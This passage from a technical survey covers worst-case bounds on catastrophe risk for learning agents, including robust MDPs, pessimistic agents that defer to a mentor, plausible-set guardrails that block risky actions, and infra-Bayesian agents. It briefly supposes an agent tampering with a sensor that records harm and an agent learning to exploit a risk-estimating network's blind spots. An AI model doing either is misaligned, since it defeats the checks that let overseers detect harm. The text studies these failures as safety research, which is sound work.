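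Even a small danger from waiting can make the bound impossible to meet. Suppose two environments look identical until the agent has to decide. Acting is fatal in one, while waiting is fatal with probability q in the other. If the agent acts with probability x, its risks are x and q(1 − x). The worst-case risk is the larger of the two, which is lowest when they are equal, at x = q/(1 + q). That minimum is also q/(1 + q). If q is 1, the minimum is 50%, as in the two-action example. If q is 1%, it is 0.99%, almost ten times a tolerance of 0.1%.

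Some latent dangers become more likely to cause harm the longer the agent waits. A simple model divides states into safe ones, dangerous ones in which a catastrophe may occur at any step, and ones in which it has already occurred. If the tolerance is 0.1% and each step in a dangerous state has a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the total risk from waiting reaches the tolerance after ten steps and 63% after 10,000. Waiting can therefore satisfy the bound over a short horizon but violate it over a long one.

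Escaping danger may itself be risky. Suppose an agent must enter a 30-digit binary code to shut down a failing reactor. Entering or deleting a digit takes one step, each step has a risk of about 1 in 24 million, and confirming a wrong code is immediately fatal. The class contains one environment for each of 1,000 candidate codes.

An agent that knew the code would finish in about 30 steps, at a risk of roughly one in 800,000. An agent that doesn't know the code exceeds a 0.1% risk tolerance if it waits more than about 24,000 steps, and if it picks a candidate at random, it is wrong 99.9% of the time. A mentor who recognises the right code when it appears, but otherwise presses keys at random, would need roughly a billion steps to reach it, and the reactor would almost certainly fail first.

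The agent and the mentor can do better together, because the agent can enter the candidates and the mentor can recognise the right one. For a fixed number of candidates, some learning algorithm has a catastrophe risk at most proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the length of the code, if the risk per step shrinks fast enough as n grows. So if the code is long enough, the pair can avoid a catastrophe that the mentor alone could not. But the bound shrinks so slowly that, ignoring the constant of proportionality, it reaches 0.1% only when the code has a trillion digits.

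The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a parallel objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The principle holds, roughly, that regulators should guard against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein argues that strong versions forbid every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. For example, delaying a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves some of them untreated. On this view, the principle seems to give guidance only when people overlook the risks on one side. Similarly, if designers list the dangers of acting but forget those of waiting, their bound will support having the agent do nothing, but only because of that omission.

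### Planning against a set of transition probabilities

Research on *robust Markov decision processes* (robust MDPs) has examined worst-case planning in detail. In a robust MDP, the designers do not know the exact transition probabilities, only a set that contains them, called the ambiguity set. A planner scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over this set, then chooses the policy with the highest score. If the reward is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this policy has the lowest worst-case risk of catastrophe.

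*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proposed this approach because planners usually estimate transition probabilities from past data, and small errors in the estimates can make a plan much worse. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed a similar method for routing aircraft. Both journal versions appeared in 2005.

The method works backwards from the end of the run. Write R(s) for the worst-case risk from state s. It is 1 if a catastrophe has occurred and 0 if the run has ended safely. Otherwise,

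R(s) = min over a of max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × R(s′), summing over the next states s′.

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions of the next state after action a in state s, and R(s′) is the risk from the next state s′ with one fewer step remaining. The planner computes each action's risk under the worst distribution in the set, then picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk.

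Iyengar shows that, for several common types of set, this takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. For general ambiguity sets, even calculating the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

The recursion is fast because it assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the worst distribution can be chosen separately for every state and action, and no choice restricts a later one. Iyengar describes this as a form of independence and acknowledges that it is not always appropriate.

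Rectangularity can make a policy look much more dangerous than it is. Suppose a robot has to pass ten crossings. Inspectors have established that at most one is weak, with a 2% risk, and that the others each have a 0.1% risk. The highest possible risk for the whole trip is about 2.9%. A rectangular set lets all ten crossings be weak at once, which gives 18.3%.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a two-action example of the same problem. One action leads to a good state with probability p, the other does so with probability 1 − p, and both otherwise lead to a bad state. Even if p is unknown, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time. But if the planner allows p to differ between the actions, both can lead to the bad state with certainty, and the coin no longer helps. The less restrictive *s-rectangular* sets avoid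 this by allowing the probabilities for actions in the same state to be linked, though not those for different states.

The assumption also makes learning useless. Iyengar proves that, over a finite horizon, the best robust policy needs only the current state and the time. Remembering earlier observations doesn't help, because nature's choice at one step doesn't limit its choice at the next. Similarly, if an agent has nine unrelated actions, trying eight of them without harm gives it no evidence about the ninth.

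Enlarging the class never lowers the worst-case risk, so a policy that passes the test with a rectangular set also passes it with any class inside that set. A policy that fails may still be acceptable, because the failure may come from combinations of probabilities that the designers know are impossible.

Grand-Clément describes several alternatives to rectangular sets. One, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states can depart from their expected behaviour, which would suit the ten crossings. In many applications, a few shared parameters determine the transition probabilities of many states. For such cases, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that policies based only on the current state may no longer be the best. It is also generally unclear whether a step-by-step recursion can find the worst case efficiently.

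### How large the set should be

Planners usually build the ambiguity set by measuring how often each outcome followed each action, then including every distribution within a certain distance of those frequencies. A standard formula for the distance is

√[(2/n) × ln(k × b × 2ᵏ / δ)].

Here n is the number of times someone has observed the action in that state, k is the number of states, b is the number of actions, and δ is the tolerated chance that the true probabilities lie outside the set. The distance adds up the differences between all the probabilities, so it counts any probability that moves from harmless outcomes to a fatal one twice, and the most that can move is half the distance.

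With five states, one action and a δ of 5%, the distance after 100 trials without a catastrophe is about 0.40, so the worst-case risk on the next trial is still 20%. Reducing this to 0.1% would take about four million such trials. An untried action has an n of zero, so its set contains every distribution, including one in which catastrophe is certain.

Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, call solutions based on such sets "hopelessly conservative". One reason is that the sets allow for errors that do not affect the risk. If four outcomes are equally harmless and the fifth is a catastrophe, only the fifth's probability matters, but the formula allows for errors in all five probabilities. Another reason is that the bound holds for every policy at once, while the designers need it only for the policy they will use.

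Their method starts with a prior over the transition probabilities, updates it on the data and builds a set of transition probabilities just large enough for the policies the planner is likely to choose. The chosen policy's worst-case reward over this set must be no higher than its true reward, but the set doesn't have to contain the true probabilities. They count a violation whenever the worst-case reward is higher than what the policy would really earn. At 95% confidence, a method that is no more cautious than necessary should have violations about 5% of the time.

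The 2019 preprint of *Beyond Confidence Regions* reports a test with one action and five possible outcomes, in which the usual sets had violations in 0% of cases and the new sets in 5%. In two larger problems, including one on controlling a growing population, every robust method had a violation rate of 0%, so even the new sets were more cautious than necessary. An earlier paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), found that the new method's bounds were almost twice as tight as those of ordinary Bayesian sets. It attributes the remaining caution partly to rectangularity and partly to adding up the possible errors across states.

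This improvement depends on the prior. Russel and Petrik note that their method does not work for designers who need a guarantee that holds whatever the true probabilities are. These designers would get a less cautious bound, but a wrong prior could again mislead them.

Designers can also make the sets smaller by assuming too much. To help the usual sets in their experiments, Russel and Petrik treated any transition missing from the data as impossible. This is reasonable for comparing methods on a known problem, but in a safety assessment it would assign zero risk to every catastrophe nobody had yet seen.

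Cohen and Hutter raise a related objection to robust planning in general. The methods assume that the designers already know approximately what all the transition probabilities are. An agent that learned them from experience would have to observe every failure that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

### When pessimism does harm

A very pessimistic agent can also perform badly in practice. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learning rule that values each action by the worst result the agent has ever had from it. Chris Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff, where actions had partly random results. According to García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

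Gaskett's alternative mixes the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as one using Heger's rule, but it sometimes reached its goal, while the agent using Heger's rule did not. Heger's rule takes the worst case over chance outcomes in one environment, so the experiment does not directly test a bound over a class of environments. But the rule and such a bound share the weakness of counting a disaster in full, however unlikely it is.

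More recent evidence comes from Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*. They studied safety critics, which are learned functions that predict how much harm, or "cost", an action will lead to. A conservative critic deliberately overestimates the cost. On a task with a robot arm, the results were:

| Critic | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.36 | 8.19 |
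| Ordinary | 1.98 | 3.18 |
| Conservative | −1.53 | 3.91 |
| Conservative mainly where uncertain | 3.92 | 3.20 |

The conservative critic did worse than the ordinary one on both measures, although the results varied widely. Its average cost was higher than the ordinary critic's in four of the six tasks, so the extra caution did not reliably make the agent safer.

Bethell and colleagues explain that raising all the predicted costs can hide the differences between them, leaving an agent unable to tell which direction is safest. Their own critic, in the last row of the table, raises predicted costs mostly where they are uncertain and already above average. In a driving task, it predicted how cost changes from place to place much more accurately than the conservative critic did. These experiments measured average costs in simulators, so they show a problem with training agents to be pessimistic,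 not with requiring a finished policy to meet a uniform bound.

### When refusing to act is the right answer

A policy that does nothing may be what the designers should want. If they can't tell from what they know whether an action is harmless or fatal, their only reason to allow it is a prior that favours the harmless case, and that prior may be wrong. Cohen and Hutter argue that in some settings an advanced agent should take a novel series of actions only when it is quite sure that what it has learned applies to them.

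Designers can also use a strict bound to decide not to deploy an agent. Russel and Petrik value cautious estimates of reward partly because people can learn from them that a policy may not be good enough. Similarly, if an agent can meet the bound only by staying idle, the designers can conclude that they lack the knowledge to use it safely.

Worst-case planning can also reduce the average return very little. In an example from Heger that García and Fernández repeat, one policy earns about 311 points on average but may earn only about 44, while another always earns about 310. Choosing by the worst case gives up about one point on average and removes the risk of earning only 44.

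This defence depends on which environments are in the class. If the class contains every computable environment, the bound excludes well-tested actions along with reckless ones, so the designers learn nothing about a particular action from its refusal. If they had a specific reason to include each environment, a refusal points to a danger they have not yet ruled out.

### Listing the safe actions

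Before training an agent to meet a uniform bound, designers can carry out the first step of the expanding safety envelope themselves and list the actions that are safe in every environment in the class. For a warehouse robot, the check might look like this:

| Action | All equipment works | The ramp is icy | The lift brake is broken | The charger overheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fatal |
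| Follow the marked lane | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Take the ramp | Safe | Fatal | Safe | Safe |
| Take the lift | Safe | Safe | Fatal | Safe |

Without the last column, the robot could safely stay on the charger or follow the lane. Adding that column means staying still is no longer a safe default, which leaves following the lane as the only safe action. A fifth environment, in which a forklift ignores the lane markings, would leave no safe action. If the robot then had to choose one action without further information, its best option would be to pick one of the four at random, with a worst-case risk of 25%.

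An action belongs on the list only if the agent can continue safely after it until the end of the horizon. Otherwise the list would include actions that only postpone a catastrophe, such as waiting beside a failing reactor. As with Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy, the same continuation must work in all the environments the agent cannot yet tell apart.

For each action that fails, the table shows which environment makes it fail. The designers can then inspect the lift brake, put grit on the ramp or install a temperature alarm on the charger. They can also remove an environment from the class, but not just because it blocks a useful action.

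Finally, the designers should compare the list with the robot's task. If the robot has to deliver goods upstairs and neither the ramp nor the lift is on the list, a policy that meets a strict bound will almost never make the delivery. Further training will not change this unless the robot can safely find out whether the ramp or the lift is sound.

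## Taking the worst case over the environments that remain plausible

Averaging the risk can hide a dangerous environment that has little weight, while limiting the risk in every environment lets a single far-fetched one rule out an action. A compromise is to use the weights only to choose which environments to consider. The designers, or the agent itself, update the prior on the history so far, keep the environments that remain plausible, and limit the highest risk among them.

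Suppose an agent is considering an action, and four environments are still possible:

| Environment | Posterior weight | Risk of the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.1% |
| C | 9.9% | 2% |
| D | 0.1% | 100% |

The average risk is about 0.33%, and the worst-case risk over the whole class is 100%. If the plausible set has to hold more than 95% of the posterior, it consists of A, B and C, and its highest risk is 2%. With a tolerance of 1%, the action passes the average-risk test but fails the other two. If the set has to hold only 85% of the posterior, A and B are enough, so its highest risk is 0.1% and the action passes the plausible-set test.

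Small errors in the weights often don't change the bound, because it is the worst case over every environment in the set, regardless of their weights. But an error that adds D to the set raises the bound from 2% to 100%.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter build an idealised agent on this principle. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent does the following:

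1. It ranks the environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β.
2. It finds the lowest value that each policy has in any environment of this set. Value here means expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It follows the policy whose lowest value is highest.

With β at 0.95, the set in the example is again A, B and C. Suppose crossing a bridge has a value of 0.9 in A and B but only 0.2 in C, where the bridge is weak, and taking the road has a value of 0.5 in all three. Crossing the bridge has the higher average, but the agent takes the road because its worst-case value is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the bridge.

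An agent this cautious seldom tries anything new, so a mentor does the exploring. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one environment from its posterior. It also draws one model of the mentor from a second posterior, which it updates only when the mentor acts. It calculates the value X of letting this modelled mentor act in this environment from now on. The agent's own pessimistic value Y is the highest value it can guarantee across the plausible set. The agent asks for help if X exceeds Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is zero. For example, if X is 0.9, Y is 0.5 and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20% chance of asking.

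Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. They assume that the agent's priors give positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the true rewards stay above some fixed positive number. The proof relies on all the environments in the set eventually predicting nearly the same observations as the true one along the agent's own path. The results hold only in the limit, so designers cannot use them to calculate how long the agent will depend on the mentor.

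### Leaving unprecedented events to the mentor

The agent's safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. An event is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as opening a valve while the pump is running. The guarantee needs two assumptions about computation:

- The agent's class contains every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and the true environment is one of them.
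- A program can check, within matching limits, whether an action taken after a given history makes the event happen.

For any such event, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it goes to zero as β approaches 1, so with probability approaching 1, either the mentor causes the event first or it never happens. The designers do not have to describe the event or even recognise it when it occurs.

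The proof uses a fatal twin of the true environment, in which rewards are zero forever once the event has happened. A program can simulate the twin by running the true environment and checking for the event at each step, so the twin is in the class. If the twin's prior weight is c times the true environment's weight w, the ratio of their weights stays at c until the event happens, as with any fatal twin.

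If the twin's posterior weight is above 1 − β, the plausible set has to include it, because the other environments together hold less than β. Any policy that causes the event at once then has a lowest value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive lowest value, and if there is none, it asks the mentor. The agent can therefore cause the event only if misleading observations push the twin's weight down to 1 − β or below. The probability that this ever happens is at most

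(1 − β) / (c × w).

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of one in a thousand, and the twin has a thousandth of that. To keep the probability at or below 1%, the designers need a β of at least 99.999999%. They can lower this requirement by letting the mentor act alone for a while first. If the true environment's weight rises to a half, a β of 99.9995% is enough. The mentor's actions do not improve c, because the twin and the true environment keep making the same predictions.

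In practice, the designers cannot calculate c for an event they have not thought of. If their prior gives more weight to shorter programs, they can at best assume that some program below a certain length would recognise the event. The agent also cannot be computed except for very simple classes of environments.

The theorem applies to useful events as well as harmful ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't cause an explosion or make a successful repair unless the mentor has done so first. Once the mentor has made the repair and the rewards continue, the observations rule out the twin environment in which that repair was fatal.

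As a corollary, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, if a program within the limits can identify such actions. But the agent does not become a copy of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives a reward of 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, and an observer who tests the record will eventually be 99% certain that the choices did not come from a fair coin.

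This certainty is an unprecedented event. If β is close to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, even though the agent's choices introduced the bias. Similarly, the agent's earlier actions might help create a situation in which the mentor then completes a catastrophe. The designers can rule this out only if they can trust the mentor in every situation the agent can bring about.

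### How far the true theory's weight can fall

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the compromise to single actions. Their guardrail is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm could be too high. They call each candidate description of the world a theory.

They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but we don't know which. If that member predicts harm and the others do not, the committee's average estimate of the risk will be too low. The highest estimate can never be lower than the correct one. When some theories fit the data much better than others, the guardrail can ignore the least plausible ones, as long as it keeps the true one.

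The chance of dropping the true theory depends on how far its posterior weight can fall. Let p be its weight now, P\*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and Q(z) the average probability of z over all theories, weighted by the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is p × P\*(z) / Q(z). Its inverse is therefore

(1/p) × Q(z) / P\*(z).

Since the true theory generates the observations, the expected value of this inverse is

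Σ P\*(z) × (1/p) × Q(z) / P\*(z) = (1/p) × Σ Q(z) ≤ 1/p,

summing over the observations that are possible under the true theory. The factors P\*(z) cancel, and the probabilities Q(z) add up to at most 1. On average, then, the inverse weight never rises.

Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, covers this situation. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise, someone could buy a share at the starting price, sell it if the price ever reached that level, and expect a profit from a share that never rises on average. Applied to the inverse weight, the inequality shows that

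P(the true theory's weight ever falls below δ × its prior weight) ≤ δ.

With δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior weight, however long the run is and however the agent chooses its actions.

In general, the bound cannot be much tighter. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 100%. After that, the two theories make identical predictions. The observation occurs 5% of the time, and when it does, the true theory's weight drops to about 0.05% and stays there.

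### From a plausible set to a bound on harm

The simplest way to use this result is to multiply each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm, take the largest product, and divide it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this bound. But the bound is often useless. With 1,024 theories that are equally likely under the prior and δ at 5%, the bound is 20,480 times the largest product, so a theory with a posterior weight of 1% and a 1% probability of harm is enough to push it above 1.

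Bengio and colleagues get a stronger bound by first choosing a plausible set. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep a theory if

its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it).

In the four-environment example, C has 9.9% of the weight, and A, B and C together have 99.9%. C therefore stays in the set if α is 5% and drops out if α is 20%. D stays only if α is 0.1% or less.

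The sum on the right never exceeds 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α is in the set. The true theory therefore stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times its prior weight. As long as it does, the true probability of harm from any action is no higher than the highest that any theory in the set gives.

The prior still matters because it limits how large α can be. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Every theory starts with a weight of about 0.001, so all of them are in the set. The bound therefore starts out the same as a uniform bound over the class, and it loosens only as evidence removes theories.

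Suppose an action is fatal in one of the 1,024 theories and safe in the others. The agent can use the warning instrument from the earlier example, which misses a fatal action 1% of the time. One reading with no warning cuts the fatal theory's weight by a factor of about 100, which takes it below 0.00005 and out of the set. The guardrail then allows the action. If the fatal theory is true, this mistake happens 1% of the time, well below the 5% limit set by δ.

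A false theory may make the same predictions as the true one, except that it says an untried action would be fatal. Observations made before the action is taken can't rule this theory out, so the prior alone determines whether the agent may act. If the two theories start with equal weight, the false one stays in the set as long as the true one does, and the guardrail keeps blocking the action. If the false one has a prior weight of one in a trillion, it is outside the set from the beginning.

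The bound also requires the class to contain the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but the class contains only two theories, one that it lands heads 60% of the time and one that it does so 40% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5. A fair coin will eventually produce 25 more heads than tails, which makes the odds about 25,000 to 1 and removes the second theory from the plausible set if α is 0.00005. Later, a surplus of tails will remove the first theory instead. If only one of the theories predicts harm, the guardrail will sometimes leave that theory out, even though neither is true.

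Designers must also convert the limit on each action into a limit on the whole run. If the guardrail blocks every action with a bound above C, the risk over T steps is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − C)ᵀ.

The first term covers the chance that the true theory is dropped from the set. To keep the total over 25 steps at about 1%, the designers could set δ at 0.5% and C at 0.02%. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α would then have to be below about 0.000005.

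A small α can also help when the agent might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data favours either. A small enough α keeps both in the set. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false record would be evidence against the first theory.

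### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see, and one more such list is hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a one. Actual rewards vary around this average with a variance of 1. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, and the agent initially gives them equal weight.

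The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, set at roughly the best arm's typical average reward. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's pursuit of profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards, and the guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds C. If it rejects all ten arms, the episode ends without an explosion.

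The test compared four guardrails, which differ in how they estimate that probability:

| Guardrail | Estimated probability of an explosion |
|---|---|
| Plausible set | The highest in the set defined by α |
| Single cautious theory | The one given by the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and explosion probability |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories, weighted by the posterior |
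| Cheating | The true probability, which a real guardrail would not know |

The single cautious theory has its own guarantee, but it holds only after enough data and only if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bandit's observations don't meet the second condition because the agent's choice of arms changes as it learns.

Over 10,000 episodes, the results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. Raising C did not help much, because the guardrail still overestimated the danger. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, the reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early.

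With intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average, with sometimes fewer deaths and sometimes more. The posterior average had no deaths when C was small and many when C was larger, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail. The single cautious theory was about as restrictive as a plausible set with a low α. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when C was 0.1, because C is a limit for each step, not for the whole episode.

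In another test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no rejections and no deaths. Bengio and colleagues counted how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is about 49% when α is 0.0005, and it guarantees nothing once α exceeds 0.001. For larger values of α, the actual frequency was well above the guarantee. But the overall frequency was misleading. When α was large, arms with a true explosion probability of 50% usually got estimates that were too low, and the estimates that were high enough came mostly from less dangerous arms.

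The experiment favours the posterior average in one respect. The program drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the prior was exactly right. A plausible set is most useful when the prior is somewhat wrong, which this experiment did not test.

The main practical problem is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are safe. Finding the plausible set is also much harder than approximating the posterior. If a neural network estimates the risk instead, an agent may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

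### Several priors instead of one

Another approach replaces the single prior with a set of priors and gives them no weights. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) developed the standard theory. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Another contains 100 balls, each black or red, but nobody knows how many there are of each colour. A person can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns.

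People typically have no preference between black and red, but prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they choose. No single prior explains this, because black and red in the second urn would both need probabilities below 50%, and the two must add up to 100%. A set of priors can explain it. If the probability of black in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, the worst-case expected payoff of either bet on that urn is $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

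Under *maxmin expected utility*, a person judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the option for which this is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences fit this rule for some closed, convex set of priors exactly when they satisfy five axioms. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) Three of the axioms are standard requirements of consistency. The other two are:

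- *Certainty-independence*: if a person prefers one option to another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same sure outcome does not change the preference.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose a colour for the second urn guarantees a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

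For catastrophe risk, the rule limits the highest average over a set W of priors:

max over w in W of Σ w(ν) × r(π, ν) ≤ ε.

If W contains one prior, this is the prior-relative definition. If it contains every prior, this is the worst-case definition, which corresponds to Wald's minimax rule. The set of contaminated priors discussed earlier lies between these extremes.

In the two-action example, suppose the designers are willing to say only that the first environment, where *a* is safe, has a probability between 70% and 90%. Always taking *a* then has an average risk between 10% and 30%, so its worst-case risk is 30%. If the range is 40% to 60%, always taking *a* has a worst-case risk of 60%, while tossing a coin once to choose an action has a worst-case risk of 50%, so the agent does better to toss the coin.

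The set must contain the correct prior to limit the average risk under that prior. To limit the risk in the true environment for every policy, it must contain the prior that puts all its weight on that environment. The theorem doesn't help in choosing the set, because it derives the set from preferences the person already has.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A plausible set cannot provide a guarantee if the true environment is missing from the class, as it may well be for an agent in the real world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism* addresses this by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of an environment's behaviour. For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, rather than the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives.

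*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it are much harder to predict, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot has done before. A hypothesis could give precise probabilities for the objects and a wide set of possibilities for the people.

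A hypothesis is true if, after every history and for every action, the environment's actual distribution lies in the hypothesis's set. The distribution may differ each time, and may even vary adversarially. The class therefore only needs to include a true partial description of the environment. Several hypotheses can be true at once. A hypothesis whose set contains every distribution is always true, but it guarantees nothing.

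The agent judges an action by its lowest expected reward under a hypothesis. The guaranteed value of a hypothesis is the highest such reward that any action has. Regret over T rounds is

T × guaranteed value − expected total reward,

in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that one arm of a bandit pays at least 0.7 per round on average. If the agent's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, it earns at least 6,900 points. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in the class does about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers, or better. Measuring regret against the best action in hindsight would be too demanding, since in some robust MDPs this regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

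Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can be kept to roughly √T growth in a bandit whose hypotheses have a linear structure and in a robust MDP with finitely many states and actions, where T is the number of episodes. The previous bound for the robust MDP grew with T^(2/3). Going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies √T by 10 and T^(2/3) by about 22. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can achieve the same growth.

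Their method learns which hypotheses are true by running a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The method sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. This prevents a true hypothesis from winning for long, which limits how long the predictions can remain wrong. For a finite class, the limit on the total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as it does for Bayesian updating.

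These bounds do not solve the problem of traps. In the robust MDP, the agent starts again after each episode, so a total regret of 100 could consist of 100 ruined episodes. If a trap lasted beyond the episode, every action would earn nothing from then on. A true hypothesis would have to allow zero reward for every action, so its guaranteed value would be zero and even a reckless agent would have no regret. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, what an agent should do in an environment that may contain traps is a big open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory.

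### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Designers can give weights to some of its hypotheses and leave others unweighted. If every hypothesis has a weight and gives precise probabilities, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

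The agent needs a special rule for updating, because an observation can change which member of a set is the worst. If it discarded the outcomes that had not happened and recalculated the worst case, it might abandon a plan that had been best from the start. It therefore records the value of those outcomes under each member of the set and adds this value to later calculations, which keeps its choices consistent with the original plan.

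In the first test of robustness, one arm's probability of paying out was between 30% and 70%, and the other's was between 40% and 80%. The probabilities could change at every step, possibly in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It would not switch even if the first arm kept paying more, because past results don't constrain the probabilities at the next step. The Bayesian agents in the comparison had priors that put all their weight on one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

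A second test included a trap. One arm paid 1 point with a probability of 70%, and the other with a probability of 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000 points on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent gave equal weight to the two possibilities for which arm paid better, but no weights to safe and risky worlds. The results for agents that always chose the arm they rated highest were:

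| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Its prior weight on risky worlds | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. It outperformed only a Bayesian agent whose prior was severely wrong. Posterior sampling barely helped that agent, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent also depended on its designers having included the risky worlds in its set. If the set had contained only safe worlds, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the trapped arm.

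In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe by giving up the better arm. It lost an average of 0.4 points each time it pulled the worse arm, so its median regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The Bayesian agent lost 1,000 points to a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, which averages to about 15 points per run. A designer who cares only about average reward would therefore choose the Bayesian agent here, but one who tolerates at most a 1% chance of catastrophe would have to reject it.

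## Asking a mentor for help when the guarantee rests on a prior

In the two-action example, a mentor who knows which action is safe can help the agent where a better way of weighing evidence can't, because the agent has no evidence before its first action. If the agent lets the mentor choose once and watches, it learns which environment it is in and can act alone from then on. This single request reduces its worst-case risk from at least 50% to zero.

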